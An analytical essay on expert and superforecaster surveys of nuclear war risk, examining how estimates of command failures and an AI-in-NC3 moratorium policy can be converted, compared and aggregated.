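The experts were far from a consensus on their 5% estimate. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, and two experts answered zero. The superforecasters were closer together in absolute terms, with a middle half from 0.15% to 2.3%, although the top of that range is still about fifteen times the bottom. The public's middle half ran from 1% to 35%.

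The experts' and superforecasters' estimates overlap a good deal. At least a quarter of the experts gave estimates no higher than the median superforecaster's, so summarizing the results as 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters makes the groups seem more sharply divided than they were.

In their written explanations, participants with high estimates mentioned tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decay of arms control. Some also feared that disinformation or a misunderstanding could cause escalation. Those with low estimates pointed out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that leaders have strong reasons to avoid a war that would destroy their own countries. They also thought that better safety mechanisms had made mistaken launches less likely. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large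 exchange aimed at cities. Someone could accept that last argument and still expect a mistaken launch, which is one reason the catastrophe figure is a poor substitute for the probability of a command failure.

Williams and colleagues also asked which conflict would be the main cause if a catastrophe occurred. Among experts who had not chosen to answer questions about a given region, and so had less reason to favour it, the medians were 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for the Korean peninsula, 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% for China and the United States. A forecast about AI in American warning systems, where most of the public evidence is, would therefore cover only part of what worried these experts.

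### The estimates nearest to a command failure

In the first survey, respondents gave a separate probability for each of the three kinds of detonation that Barrett and colleagues defined. The estimates cover detonations, other than tests, before 1 January 2030. The ranges in brackets show the middle half of the answers.

| Detonation before 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent (leaders wrongly believe they are under attack) | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) |
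| Accidental (no order from leaders) | 1.0% (0.01–10%) | 0.05% (0.01–0.3%) |
| Deliberate (leaders act on accurate information) | 1.0% (0.1–10%) | 0.5% (0.1–2%) |

Experts and superforecasters disagree most about inadvertent detonation, which includes a launch on a false warning. The median expert thought an inadvertent detonation slightly more likely than a deliberate one, while the median superforecaster thought it a fifth as likely as a deliberate one.

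Experts and superforecasters disagree sharply about whether nuclear command will fail, much more than they do about the catastrophe question. The experts' median is 13 times the superforecasters' for an inadvertent detonation and 20 times for an accidental one, compared with five times for a catastrophe and twice for a deliberate detonation. The groups roughly agree about large political events. Superforecasters put the chance that Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 at 30%, above the experts' 25%, and the chance that China invades Taiwan by then at 19%, compared with the experts' 25%.

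Some of the experts may have used 1% to mean "very unlikely". Their three medians are nearly identical, which is a little suspicious for such different events, and the middle half of their estimates runs from 0.01% to 10%, which suggests that many of them had no firm number in mind. Superforecasters are more used to distinguishing between small probabilities, so the difference between 0.1% and 0.05% probably reflects some thought, though their figures could still be wrong.

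None of these figures isolates the risk from AI. The 1.3% covers a leader's mistaken launch from any cause, whether a neural network, a faulty radar, a misread military exercise or an officer's panic. The survey's other questions don't help much. One asked whether every state with declared nuclear weapons would promise by 2030 to keep humans in control of launches, but a forecast of that promise doesn't estimate the risk of an AI failure. The second survey included a policy on AI in NC3, but participants judged its effect on the risk of catastrophe from all causes.

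A forecaster whose answers are consistent can't rate an inadvertent detonation to which AI contributed as more likely than an inadvertent detonation from any cause. The medians for any cause therefore put a ceiling on the probability of an AI-related inadvertent detonation before 2030, at 1.3% for the experts and 0.1% for the superforecasters. How far the probability falls below that ceiling depends on the share of inadvertent detonations to which AI would contribute, which nobody asked the forecasters to estimate. If that share were one in five, the experts' figure would imply 1.3% × 0.2 = 0.26%, and the superforecasters' 0.1% × 0.2 = 0.02%.

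The survey sets no such upper limit on the probability of AI-related command failures in general. Most of them would probably end without a launch, as the alarms of 1979 and 1983 did, and the survey's estimates don't cover failures of that kind. The probability of such a failure could be 20% or more without contradicting any answer in the survey.

### Converting to a yearly probability

The catastrophe question covers about 21 years, the detonation questions cover fewer than six, and older surveys covered anywhere from five years to a century. Comparing their estimates requires a common unit, usually the probability per year.

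Suppose that the risk is the same every year, and call it q. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − q, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − q)^n. That must equal 1 − p, where p is the probability over the whole period. Solving for q gives:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

The experts' estimate is 5% over the 21 years from 2024 through 2044. If the probability is the same every year, that is about 0.24% a year (1 − 0.95^(1/21) ≈ 0.0024). By the same calculation, the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.05% a year, and the public's 10% is about 0.5% a year.

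Dividing 5% by 21 gives almost the same answer, but division becomes less accurate as probabilities grow. A 29% chance over 50 years is 0.58% a year by division and 0.68% by the formula. Later years add less to the total than division assumes, because the first nuclear war may already have happened by then.

The same formula converts the detonation estimates to annual rates, so they can be compared with the catastrophe estimates. The period from spring 2024 to the start of 2030 is about 5.7 years, so the experts' 1.3% for an inadvertent detonation is equivalent to 0.23% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.1% to just under 0.02% a year.

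All of this assumes constant risk, which hardly anybody believes. The danger of nuclear war was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in a quiet month of 1995. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin before the end of 2022. This is about seven times the yearly rate that the superforecasters' 1% implies for the two decades from 2024. Both estimates could be reasonable, since the first was made during a crisis and the second averages over good years and bad.

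The assumption of a constant yearly risk is especially hard to justify for AI, because AI's share of the risk will probably change if it spreads through command systems over the next two decades. A yearly risk that rose steadily from 0.1% in 2024 to 0.39% in 2044 would also produce a 5% chance of catastrophe over the period. The average of 0.24% would then be more than double the risk in 2024 and more than a third below the risk in 2044. The yearly figure is useful for comparing surveys, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular year.

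### How earlier surveys compare

Experts have estimated the probability of nuclear war several times before. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked nuclear specialists and interested laypeople about the next 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed proliferation and national security experts in 2005. The Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled 50 national security experts in 2015. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both experts and superforecasters about nuclear war in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

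| Survey | Event | Horizon | Sample | Median | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat, beyond a warning shot | 50 years | 11 nuclear experts; 23 non-experts | 29%; 30% | 0.68%; 0.71% |
| Lugar, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 10 years | 79 experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear war that kills more people than the Second World War (about 80 million) | 20 years | 50 experts | 5% | 0.26% |
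| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | To 2050 | 12 or 13 nuclear experts; 88 superforecasters | 3.4%; 1.8% | 0.12%; 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years | To 2045 | 110 experts; 41 superforecasters | 5%; 1% | 0.24%; 0.05% |

Williams and colleagues describe the poll in the PS21 row in two ways. Their text gives a median of 5% over 25 years, but their table gives a median of 6.8% by 2030 and a yearly rate of 0.45%. PS21's own announcement is also inconsistent about the period, giving 6.8% over 20 years in its summary and 6.8% over 25 years in the paragraph below it.

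PS21 asked its experts about a 20-year period. The 6.8% is the midpoint between their mean answer of 8.53% and their median of 5%, which is an unusual way to summarize a poll, and not the median itself. PS21 also appears to have swapped the "mean" and "median" headings for most of the questions in its full report. The median of 5% over 20 years gives 0.26% a year. Even 6.8% would give only 0.35%, so the published 0.45% is too high either way. The error is small compared with the disagreements among the experts, but it would make 2015 look almost twice as dangerous as 2024, although the medians are practically equal.

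Most of the remaining variation comes from differences in the events being forecast. Tetlock and Lugar asked about any nuclear attack, and their rates are the highest. Lugar's 2.2% a year amounts to a 37% chance over 21 years, more than seven times what experts in 2024 gave to a catastrophe. When the forecasts were made may explain part of the gap. PS21 quotes Nikolas Gvosdev of the US Naval War College, who recalled that a decade before its poll the main worry had been non-state actors in failing states. A single terrorist bomb would count as a nuclear attack but would almost certainly not kill 10 million people.

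Lugar's respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack at 10% over five years and 20% over ten. These estimates are consistent, since two five-year periods at 10% each give 1 − 0.9² = 19%. No attack followed, but that proves little, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. The Tetlock forecasts run until 2047. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a later study that draws on Tetlock's old data, scored forecasts about changes in national borders and in which states have nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show whether the same people could predict nuclear war well.

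The forecasts of death tolls are harder to reconcile. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of one that kills more than 10 million by 2045. The first event must be less likely than the second, because any event that kills 800 million people also kills more than 10 million. Extending the 2024 forecast to 2050 at the same yearly rate raises it only to 1.2%.

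Another pair of answers has the same problem. In 2022, 37 superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. In 2024, the superforecasters' medians for all three kinds of detonation before 2030 added up to 0.65%, about a sixth of the 2022 figure. Medians don't strictly add, and fewer years remained by then, but a detonation that killed nobody would count only in 2024, so the later figure should have been higher, if anything.

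The war in Ukraine probably explains some of the sixfold difference between the two surveys' medians. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon, and Forecasting Research Institute staff found that forecasters mentioned this scenario most. The two surveys also sampled partly different people. But a median that can change this much between surveys of similar people isn't precise enough to support fine distinctions. The same caution applies to the superforecasters' 0.1% estimate for an inadvertent detonation, which could easily have been 0.5% in a different year.

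Analysts who combine several kinds of evidence tend to give higher estimates. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines history, expert opinion and forecasts, and puts the chance of nuclear war at about 1.1% a year, or 21% over 21 years. The 21% is hard to compare with the experts' 5%, which has a threshold of 10 million deaths, because a nuclear war could kill far fewer people.

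### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No expert survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the catastrophe question with a new sample. The abstract for *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a Belfer Center seminar held at Harvard in October 2025, gives medians of 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These figures come from the same two-part survey, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) is a pilot study of whether such forecasting can help policymakers.

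Other recent surveys have measured how many people expect a war rather than how likely they think it is. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* describes a survey of 447 people from 72 countries, mostly strategists and foresight specialists, in November and December 2025. According to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of them foresaw another world war. The average probability they would give could still be well below 40%. If those 40% each thought war barely more likely than not, at 51%, and everyone else put it at 5%, the average would be 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 5% ≈ 23%, and the median would be 5%.

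The two methods can give very different impressions of the same danger. In the survey a year earlier, summarized in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*, 45% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that Russia and NATO would fight each other directly within ten years. The median expert in the 2024 nuclear survey gave a 5% chance that, before 2030, a conflict between Russia and the United States would kill more than 500 people in a year, and a 10% chance for a conflict between Russia and another NATO country. The 45% figure covers a longer period and a broader range of conflicts, which explains some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from counting a person who "somewhat agrees" as fully expecting war.

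The Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 practitioner survey addresses AI in nuclear command more directly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that half of respondents to its nuclear questions were concerned about integrating AI into NC3, while 21% viewed it positively. Respondents chose automation bias under time pressure as a top risk as often as they chose erroneous or ambiguous warning, and 52% chose limited transparency. These answers suggest where practitioners expect AI to go wrong, but not how often. A respondent could rank false warnings first and still think that one will lead to a launch less than once in ten thousand years.

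The survey did ask how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2050, using the same threshold of 10 million deaths as the 2024 survey. Forty percent of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance, so the median answer must have been below 5%, or less than about 0.2% a year. That estimate covers every way AI could cause mass death, including engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI as well as nuclear war. A nuclear catastrophe caused by AI would count in both surveys, so its probability can't be higher than either total, but neither survey asked respondents to estimate it.

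## Conditional forecasts of the risk from AI in nuclear command

Conditional forecasts can come closer to isolating the risk from AI than estimates that cover every cause. In the second part of their 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked for one such forecast, about a policy to restrict AI in NC3. The median expert thought the policy would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. These answers don't show that experts attribute a fifth of the risk to AI.

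### Conditional probability and relative risk

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Write P(C) for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and P(C | E) for its probability if some event E occurs. The relative risk is the ratio of the two:

relative risk = P(C | E) ÷ P(C)

A relative risk of 1 means E would leave the forecaster's estimate unchanged. A value of 3 means she would triple it, and 0.8 means she would cut it by a fifth.

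Suppose a forecaster gives the experts' median answers about an inadvertent detonation, one that leaders order in the false belief that they are under attack. She puts a catastrophe at 5% and an inadvertent detonation before 2030 at 1.3%, with a relative risk of 3. If the detonation occurs, her probability of catastrophe rises to 15%. Her probability if it doesn't occur follows from the other numbers, because P(C) is a weighted average of the two cases:

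P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(C | not E)

Here 0.05 = 0.013 × 0.15 + 0.987 × P(C | not E), so P(C | not E) is about 4.87%. Reaching 2030 without an inadvertent detonation would barely lower her estimate of C from 5%, because she already thought one unlikely.

Relative risk also has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 100%. A forecaster who starts at 5% can't give a relative risk above 20, and one who starts at 50% can't go above 2.

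### What an event reveals and what it causes

A forecaster may change her estimate of a risk after an event even if the event doesn't affect the risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. The agreement might lower the risk by limiting the number of weapons. It would also be a sign that relations had improved, which is a reason to expect less danger regardless of the treaty's terms.

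Wehsener and colleagues produced the 2022 forecasts of neural networks in American and Chinese NC3. They described understanding when and how states may adopt AI as the first step in preparing for its effects on strategic stability. An obvious next step is to ask forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if a state does adopt it. But a high estimate wouldn't necessarily mean that the forecaster thinks AI is dangerous.

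Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a tense world, in which the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and a 70% chance of a calm one, in which it is 2%. She expects governments to put AI into nuclear command with 80% probability if the world is tense and 20% if it is calm. She also thinks the AI makes no difference to the risk.

- Catastrophe overall: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 4.4%
- AI adopted: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%
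- Catastrophe if AI is adopted: (0.24 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 0.02) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 7.1%

Her relative risk is 7.1 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.6, even though she believes AI is harmless, because adoption is evidence that she is in the tense world.

Williams and colleagues asked two kinds of question. In the first survey, participants said how their forecast would change if they knew that an event would occur, so their answers include whatever the event would reveal. In the second, on policies, the researchers told participants to count only what the policy itself would cause. A relative risk of 3 for an inadvertent detonation and one of 0.8 for the AI policy therefore measure different things.

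The question about a promise by 2030 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is of the first kind. All eight states with declared nuclear weapons, meaning every nuclear-armed state except Israel, had to make the promise. They could do so separately or jointly and didn't have to mention AI, but they had to state the need for human control explicitly. A secret agreement would not count.

The American, British and French promise of 2022 already met this standard, and China's part in the Lima statement arguably does too, which would leave Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea. If all four made such a promise, a forecaster might well lower her estimate of catastrophe, but mostly because these governments had become willing to reassure their rivals. We would learn little from her answer about the danger of automated launch. Williams and colleagues do not list the statement among the events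 that moved forecasts most, which were mainly wars between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons to new owners, and deliberate or inadvertent detonations.

### The policy on AI

The AI policy applies to the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its background note told participants that today's AI systems are "error-prone" and that their ways of reaching decisions are "largely inscrutable". The policy then has four parts:

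- The five states jointly develop a framework for assessing the risks of putting an AI model into NC3. It covers the model itself (its transparency, error rate, alignment with its users' aims and vulnerability to cyberattack) and its use (how important the task is and how much autonomy the model has).
- They use the framework to identify high-risk applications.
- They begin discussions on reducing the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3.
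- They agree to a moratorium on the high-risk applications. Other uses of AI in NC3 may continue.

The policy would count as implemented if, before 1 January 2027, the five had developed or approved a framework and used it to declare a moratorium on "some applications" of AI in NC3. The scheme draws on work by Alice Saltini for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank.

The background note may have influenced the answers. It does not mention any of the ways AI might make warning more reliable, so a participant with no settled view would probably have leaned towards thinking the policy useful.

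| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median relative risk of catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Middle half of answers | 0.6–0.96 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Median absolute reduction, in percentage points | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Policy would lower the risk | 78% | 86% |
| Policy would make no difference | 22% | 14% |
| Median chance of implementation | 20% | 9% |
| The same with $500 million for a nonprofit to promote it | 30% | 12% |

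Superforecasters were slightly more likely than experts to think the policy would help, but they expected it to help much less. Experts rated the policy the most likely of the six general policies to be adopted, ahead of a crisis communications network and of "failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear state looks for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken launch. Its appeal was partly practical. Only 39% of experts ranked it among their top three of nine policies when asked what they would most like to see implemented, but 52% did when asked where $500 million should go.

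The estimates of the policy's effect and of its chance of implementation are based on different deadlines. Participants judged the effect as if work would start at once and finish before 2027, which leaves 18 years for the policy to operate before 2045. For the chance of implementation, Williams and colleagues extended the deadline to 2030. An expert who gave the median answer to both questions would expect the policy to lower the risk by about 0.2 × 20% = 4% on average, and by somewhat less if it started late.

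### Does a 20% cut mean that AI is 20% of the risk?

The 20% cut understates AI's share of the risk, because the policy plainly wouldn't remove all the risk from AI. The moratorium covers only the uses that all five governments agree are too dangerous, and they could comply by pausing something none of them wanted, such as fully automated launch. The policy text doesn't provide for inspections, and it wouldn't cover an intelligence analyst who uses a language model to summarise a report. An expert who thinks the policy would remove half of the risk from AI, but still expects a 20% cut, must attribute 40% of the risk to AI.

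One must also assume that the policy would have no other benefits. But Russian, Chinese and American officials would have to spend many months discussing how their command systems fail, which might lead to better contacts and fewer misunderstandings. The talks on cyberattacks could also protect systems that contain no AI. Participants could properly count these benefits, because the policy would cause them. Despite the instructions, some may also have counted the good relations that such an agreement would reveal. Counting either would make the 20% figure too high.

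The policy doesn't bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel either. Experts placed much of the danger in conflicts that involve these states, but the policy would leave AI in their command systems largely untouched, so 20% is again too low.

Finally, a moratorium might stop some AI that would have prevented false alarms. The 20% is then the harm avoided minus the benefits lost. An expert who thinks the paused systems would cause 25% of the risk while preventing another 5% would report a 20% cut.

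Leaving that last complication aside, the other three corrections fit into one formula:

AI's share = cut × (1 − f) ÷ (r × c)

Here f is the fraction of the cut that comes from side benefits, r is the fraction of AI risk that the policy removes in the five states, and c is the fraction of all AI risk that arises in those states. Nobody asked participants to estimate these fractions, so the values below are only illustrations.

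| Assumptions | Share implied by experts' 20% cut | Share implied by superforecasters' 7% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Large side benefits, strong policy (f = 0.6, r = 0.8, c = 0.9) | 11% | 4% |
| Small side benefits, weak policy (f = 0.1, r = 0.5, c = 0.65) | 55% | 19% |

Neither row is far-fetched. The experts' answer is compatible with AI being a minor contributor to nuclear risk or the largest one.

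Even a corrected share would overlap with others, because the same catastrophe can have several causes, and several policies could prevent it. The experts' median estimates of how much each of the six general policies would cut the risk add up to 94%. If each policy worked independently on whatever risk the others left, the six together would cut the risk by about 65%. The experts' median for the whole package was 50%, so they probably thought the policies overlapped. For example, the moratorium might prevent a false alarm from a neural network, a failsafe review might find the problem in advance, or a call between leaders might clear it up, so all three policies would get credit for preventing the same war.

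The estimates for failsafe reviews give another reason for doubt. The reviews would apply to all nine nuclear states and cover false alarms, technical malfunctions and human error, presumably including those that involve AI. Yet the experts' median estimates were the same as for the AI policy: a relative risk of 0.8, or a 20% reduction, and an absolute reduction of 0.5 points. It would be odd if pausing some uses of AI in five countries reduced the risk as much as checking for all these failures in nine. Many experts may have used "20%" to mean that a policy would help a fair amount.

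A better question would reverse the condition: if a nuclear catastrophe happens, what is the chance that AI in nuclear command contributed to it? Williams and colleagues asked a similar question about regional conflicts when they had participants divide the blame for a hypothetical catastrophe among those conflicts. Asking about AI would add one line to a survey, and participants could estimate AI's share of the risk without guessing how well a policy would work.

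### Why the medians don't multiply

A 20% cut from 5% is one percentage point, but the experts' median absolute reduction was 0.5 points. The two figures are consistent because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another, as an example with three invented experts shows.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Cut from the policy | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |
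| Expert B | 5% | 4% | 0.2 points |
| Expert C | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Median | 5% | 20% | 0.5 points |

The median chance of catastrophe comes from forecaster B, the median proportional cut in that chance from C, and the median reduction in percentage points from A. Multiplying the median chance by the median proportional cut gives a reduction of one percentage point, which doesn't match the reduction for any of the three forecasters.

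The gap between the multiplied medians and the reported median reduction can be far wider. For a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, the experts' medians multiply to 9% of 5%, or 0.45 percentage points, but the median reduction they gave was 0.01 points. For the AI policy, the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.07 points, and their reported median reduction was 0.04. The reported reductions are the better guide because they reflect each participant's own baseline and estimated cut.

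### Checking the answers against each other

Multiplying medians is still useful as a rough test of whether a group's answers are consistent. The probability of both an inadvertent detonation before 2030 and a catastrophe is P(E) × P(C | E). With the experts' medians, that is 1.3% × (3 × 5%) ≈ 0.2 percentage points, or about 4% of their total catastrophe risk. This includes catastrophes that follow the detonation but are not caused by it, so the causal part should be smaller.

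The same calculation for deliberate detonations (a 1% chance and a relative risk of 4) also gives 0.2 points, and for accidental ones (1% and 1) it gives 0.05 points, so the three kinds total about 0.45 points. But a nuclear catastrophe before 2030 requires a detonation before 2030, so this total should be at least as large as the risk of catastrophe before 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, that would be about 1.4 points of the experts' 5%. The superforecasters' medians are even less consistent, with the three kinds of detonation accounting for 0.04 points and about 0.27 points expected before 2030.

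Some forecasters in the two groups probably expect most of the danger to come after 2030, but the medians also don't show how worried the most concerned forecasters are. A quarter of the experts gave an inadvertent detonation a chance of 10% or more, and a quarter gave it a relative risk of at least 18.5. Anyone who gave a relative risk that high must have started with a catastrophe estimate below about 5.4%, or the conditional probability would exceed 100%. So the high relative risks came from people with fairly low baselines, a pattern that multiplying medians cannot reproduce.

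If inadvertent detonations kept contributing at the same rate until 2045, they would account for about 0.7 points of the experts' risk and 0.01 points of the superforecasters'. The experts' median reduction from the AI policy, a limited pause, is 0.5 points, most of that 0.7. The superforecasters' reduction is 0.04 points, more than three times their 0.01, so they seem to think the pause would remove more risk than all inadvertent detonations would create.

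The superforecasters could defend their two answers by arguing that AI may spread through command systems after 2030, making mistaken launches more common, or that AI may do much of its harm by other routes, such as bad advice that leads to a deliberate attack. One participant who thought an accidental detonation fairly likely mentioned "AI vulnerabilities" along with cyber threats. But it is at least as likely that the superforecasters answered the two questions months apart, in different frames of mind, and never compared their answers.

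Other skilled forecasters have also seen mistakes as a larger part of the danger. In 2022, Metaculus forecasters thought the most likely cause of nuclear escalation was an accident or a response to a false alarm. Two years later, the median superforecaster thought a deliberate detonation was five times as likely as an inadvertent one. The 2022 group was considering a single year, during a war in Ukraine, which may explain some of the difference. If the superforecasters had shared the 2022 group's view, their answers on AI would be easier to reconcile.

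### What happened to incoherent answers

Williams and colleagues checked each person's answers for inconsistency. Since P(C) is an average of the probabilities with and without the event, they can't both be higher or both be lower than P(C). The researchers counted answers that broke this rule as errors, along with forecasts that contradicted the participant's own written explanation. They also rejected "unintuitive" answers, such as a claim that an inadvertent detonation would lower the risk, unless the participant had explained them.

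The researchers corrected erroneous forecasts when they could tell what the participant meant, and deleted the rest. The errors they corrected were usually misplaced decimal points or the wrong number of zeros. If someone made three or more errors in a group of questions, the researchers deleted all of that person's answers in the group. This removed all the conditional forecasts about events from 19 of the 110 experts but only two of the 41 superforecasters, so the experts seem to have found these questions much harder. The researchers deleted fewer than 5% of all forecasts, but the deletions were concentrated in the conditional questions. The experts' relative risk for an inadvertent detonation is based on forecasts from only 88 people.

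The rules also affect how much agreement to read into the results for the AI policy, which no expert or superforecaster is recorded as expecting to increase the risk. That answer was on the list of unintuitive answers, so it was kept only if it came with an explanation. The same answer was on the list for four other general policies, and all four also show 0%. The only general policy for which it wasn't listed was ending the American president's sole authority to order a launch, which 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters expected to increase the risk.

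Some participants may have sincerely believed that pausing AI would make warning systems worse and not said why, but there can't have been enough of them to change the main result much. Of the 109 experts who completed the second survey, 94 have a relative risk for the AI policy, and two more can't have one because they put the chance of catastrophe at zero. Even if the remaining 13 all thought the policy would raise the risk, putting them back would leave the experts' median relative risk between 0.8 and 0.96.

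## Combining many probabilities into one number

Almost every group estimate quoted so far has been a median. Other defensible rules for combining the same answers would have produced different numbers. The choice of rule hardly matters when forecasters differ by a factor of two, but forecasts of nuclear command failures often differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In those cases, changing the rule can change the result more than most new evidence would.

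### One panel under several rules

Suppose five people estimate the chance that an AI-related false alarm reaches a national leader in the next year, and they answer 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. These answers are invented, but their spread is realistic. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of the experts' answers about an accidental detonation covered the same range.

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

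mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the average of the two middle answers if there is an even number of answers.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability to odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

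odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

Extremizing moves a combined probability further from 50%, usually by raising the combined odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

extremized odds = (combined odds)^a

The panel's odds are about 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The fifth root of their product, 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, is 0.00224, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22%. Raising 0.00224 to the power 1.5 gives odds of 0.000106, or a probability of about 0.01%. Some forecasting groups also drop the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest, so the table includes that option.

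| Rule | Panel's answer |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% |
| Arithmetic mean without the highest and lowest answers | 0.38% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% |
| Geometric mean of odds without the highest and lowest answers | 0.17% |
| Median | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a = 1.5 | 0.01% |

The top figure, 2.2% a year, is about 200 times the bottom one, 0.01%. If the rate stayed constant, such an alarm would reach a leader about once in 45 years at the top figure and about once in 10,000 years at the bottom one.

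### The arithmetic mean

One forecaster's answer of 10% accounts for 2 of the 2.2 percentage points in the panel's mean, so the other four could all have said zero without changing the result much. If she had meant 0.1% and misplaced the decimal point, correcting her answer would cut the mean to 0.25%. This kind of mistake is common enough that the 2024 survey had to check for it.

Even without typing errors, the mean tends to be too high for rare events. Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Probabilities can't go below zero, so a person whose actual view is 0.1% can err downwards by at most 0.1 percentage points but upwards by many. Random errors therefore pull the average towards 50% instead of cancelling out. The median mostly avoids this problem.

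Still, the mean is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the five forecasters is correct and has no idea which. She should give each answer a weight of one-fifth, which makes her own probability 2.2%. Most of that figure comes from the possibility that the most pessimistic forecaster is right. A government that wants to know the expected number of deaths, and has no reason to trust one forecaster over another, should take this argument seriously.

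If each person's probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, the means also add up to 100%. Suppose three people estimate which of three regional conflicts would be the main cause of a hypothetical nuclear war, and each puts 80% on a different conflict and 10% on each of the other two. The mean for each conflict is 33.3%, for a total of 100%. The medians are 10% each and total only 30%, while the geometric means of odds are about 27% each and total roughly 80%. For this reason, Williams and colleagues used means to chart which regional conflict would be the main cause of a catastrophe, although they used medians for most of their other results.

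### The median and why the surveys chose it

Williams and colleagues prefer the median partly because it is easy to calculate and understand, and outliers have little effect on it. They also point out that in the institute's earlier work, on the 2022 tournament, the median never gave the highest or lowest estimate of the rules compared. It doesn't in the invented panel either. This helps researchers who don't want their choice of rule to look slanted, but it doesn't make the median more accurate, since the correct answer could be at either end.

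The median's weakness is that it ignores how far away the other answers are. If the most worried panellist raised her estimate from 10% to 90%, the median would stay at 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would rise to 18% and the geometric mean of odds to 0.54%. A panellist already above the median could therefore raise her estimate because of something alarming she had seen in a warning centre, and the median would not change.

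This matters for the survey estimate closest to a command failure, the experts' 1.3% for an inadvertent detonation before 2030. The published quartiles, 0.1% and 10%, are enough to work out a minimum for the mean. About a quarter of the experts said at least 10%, another quarter at least 1.3%, another at least 0.1%, and the rest at least zero:

(10% + 1.3% + 0.1% + 0%) ÷ 4 ≈ 2.9%

So the experts' arithmetic mean must have been at least about 2.9%, more than double the median, and was probably higher. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.15%, compared with a median of 0.1%. The 1.3% ceiling on AI-related inadvertent detonations therefore applies to a typical expert, and someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right would need a higher one.

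Wehsener and colleagues also reported medians for their forecasts about neural networks in NC3, but for a different reason. Although Metaculus normally recommends its own weighted combination for public questions, they argued that the median was reliable here because the team of Pro Forecasters was already well calibrated. That is a good argument against putting much effort into weights, but it doesn't establish that the median is best. The median of well-calibrated forecasts can still be too cautious if each forecaster knows something the others don't.

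The median had a more practical advantage in the other 2022 project, on the war in Ukraine. Metaculus limited its Pro Forecasters to a scale from 1% to 99% on seven of the eight questions, and many of them thought the true probability was below 1%. It therefore reported a median of 1% as "≤1%". On that scale, the invented panel's answers would have been 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 10%. The median, reported as "≤1%", would still have been correct, but the geometric mean of odds would have risen from 0.22% to 1.6%, and readers would have had no sign that the scale caused the increase.

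### The geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean treats a disagreement between 0.01% and 0.1% as similar in size to one between 1% and 10%, because both are roughly tenfold. This makes sense for rare events if people's errors tend to be multiplicative, as they are when someone estimates a small probability by multiplying several uncertain factors. The difference between the two lowest answers barely affects the arithmetic mean, although one of those forecasters thinks the alarm is five times as likely as the other does.

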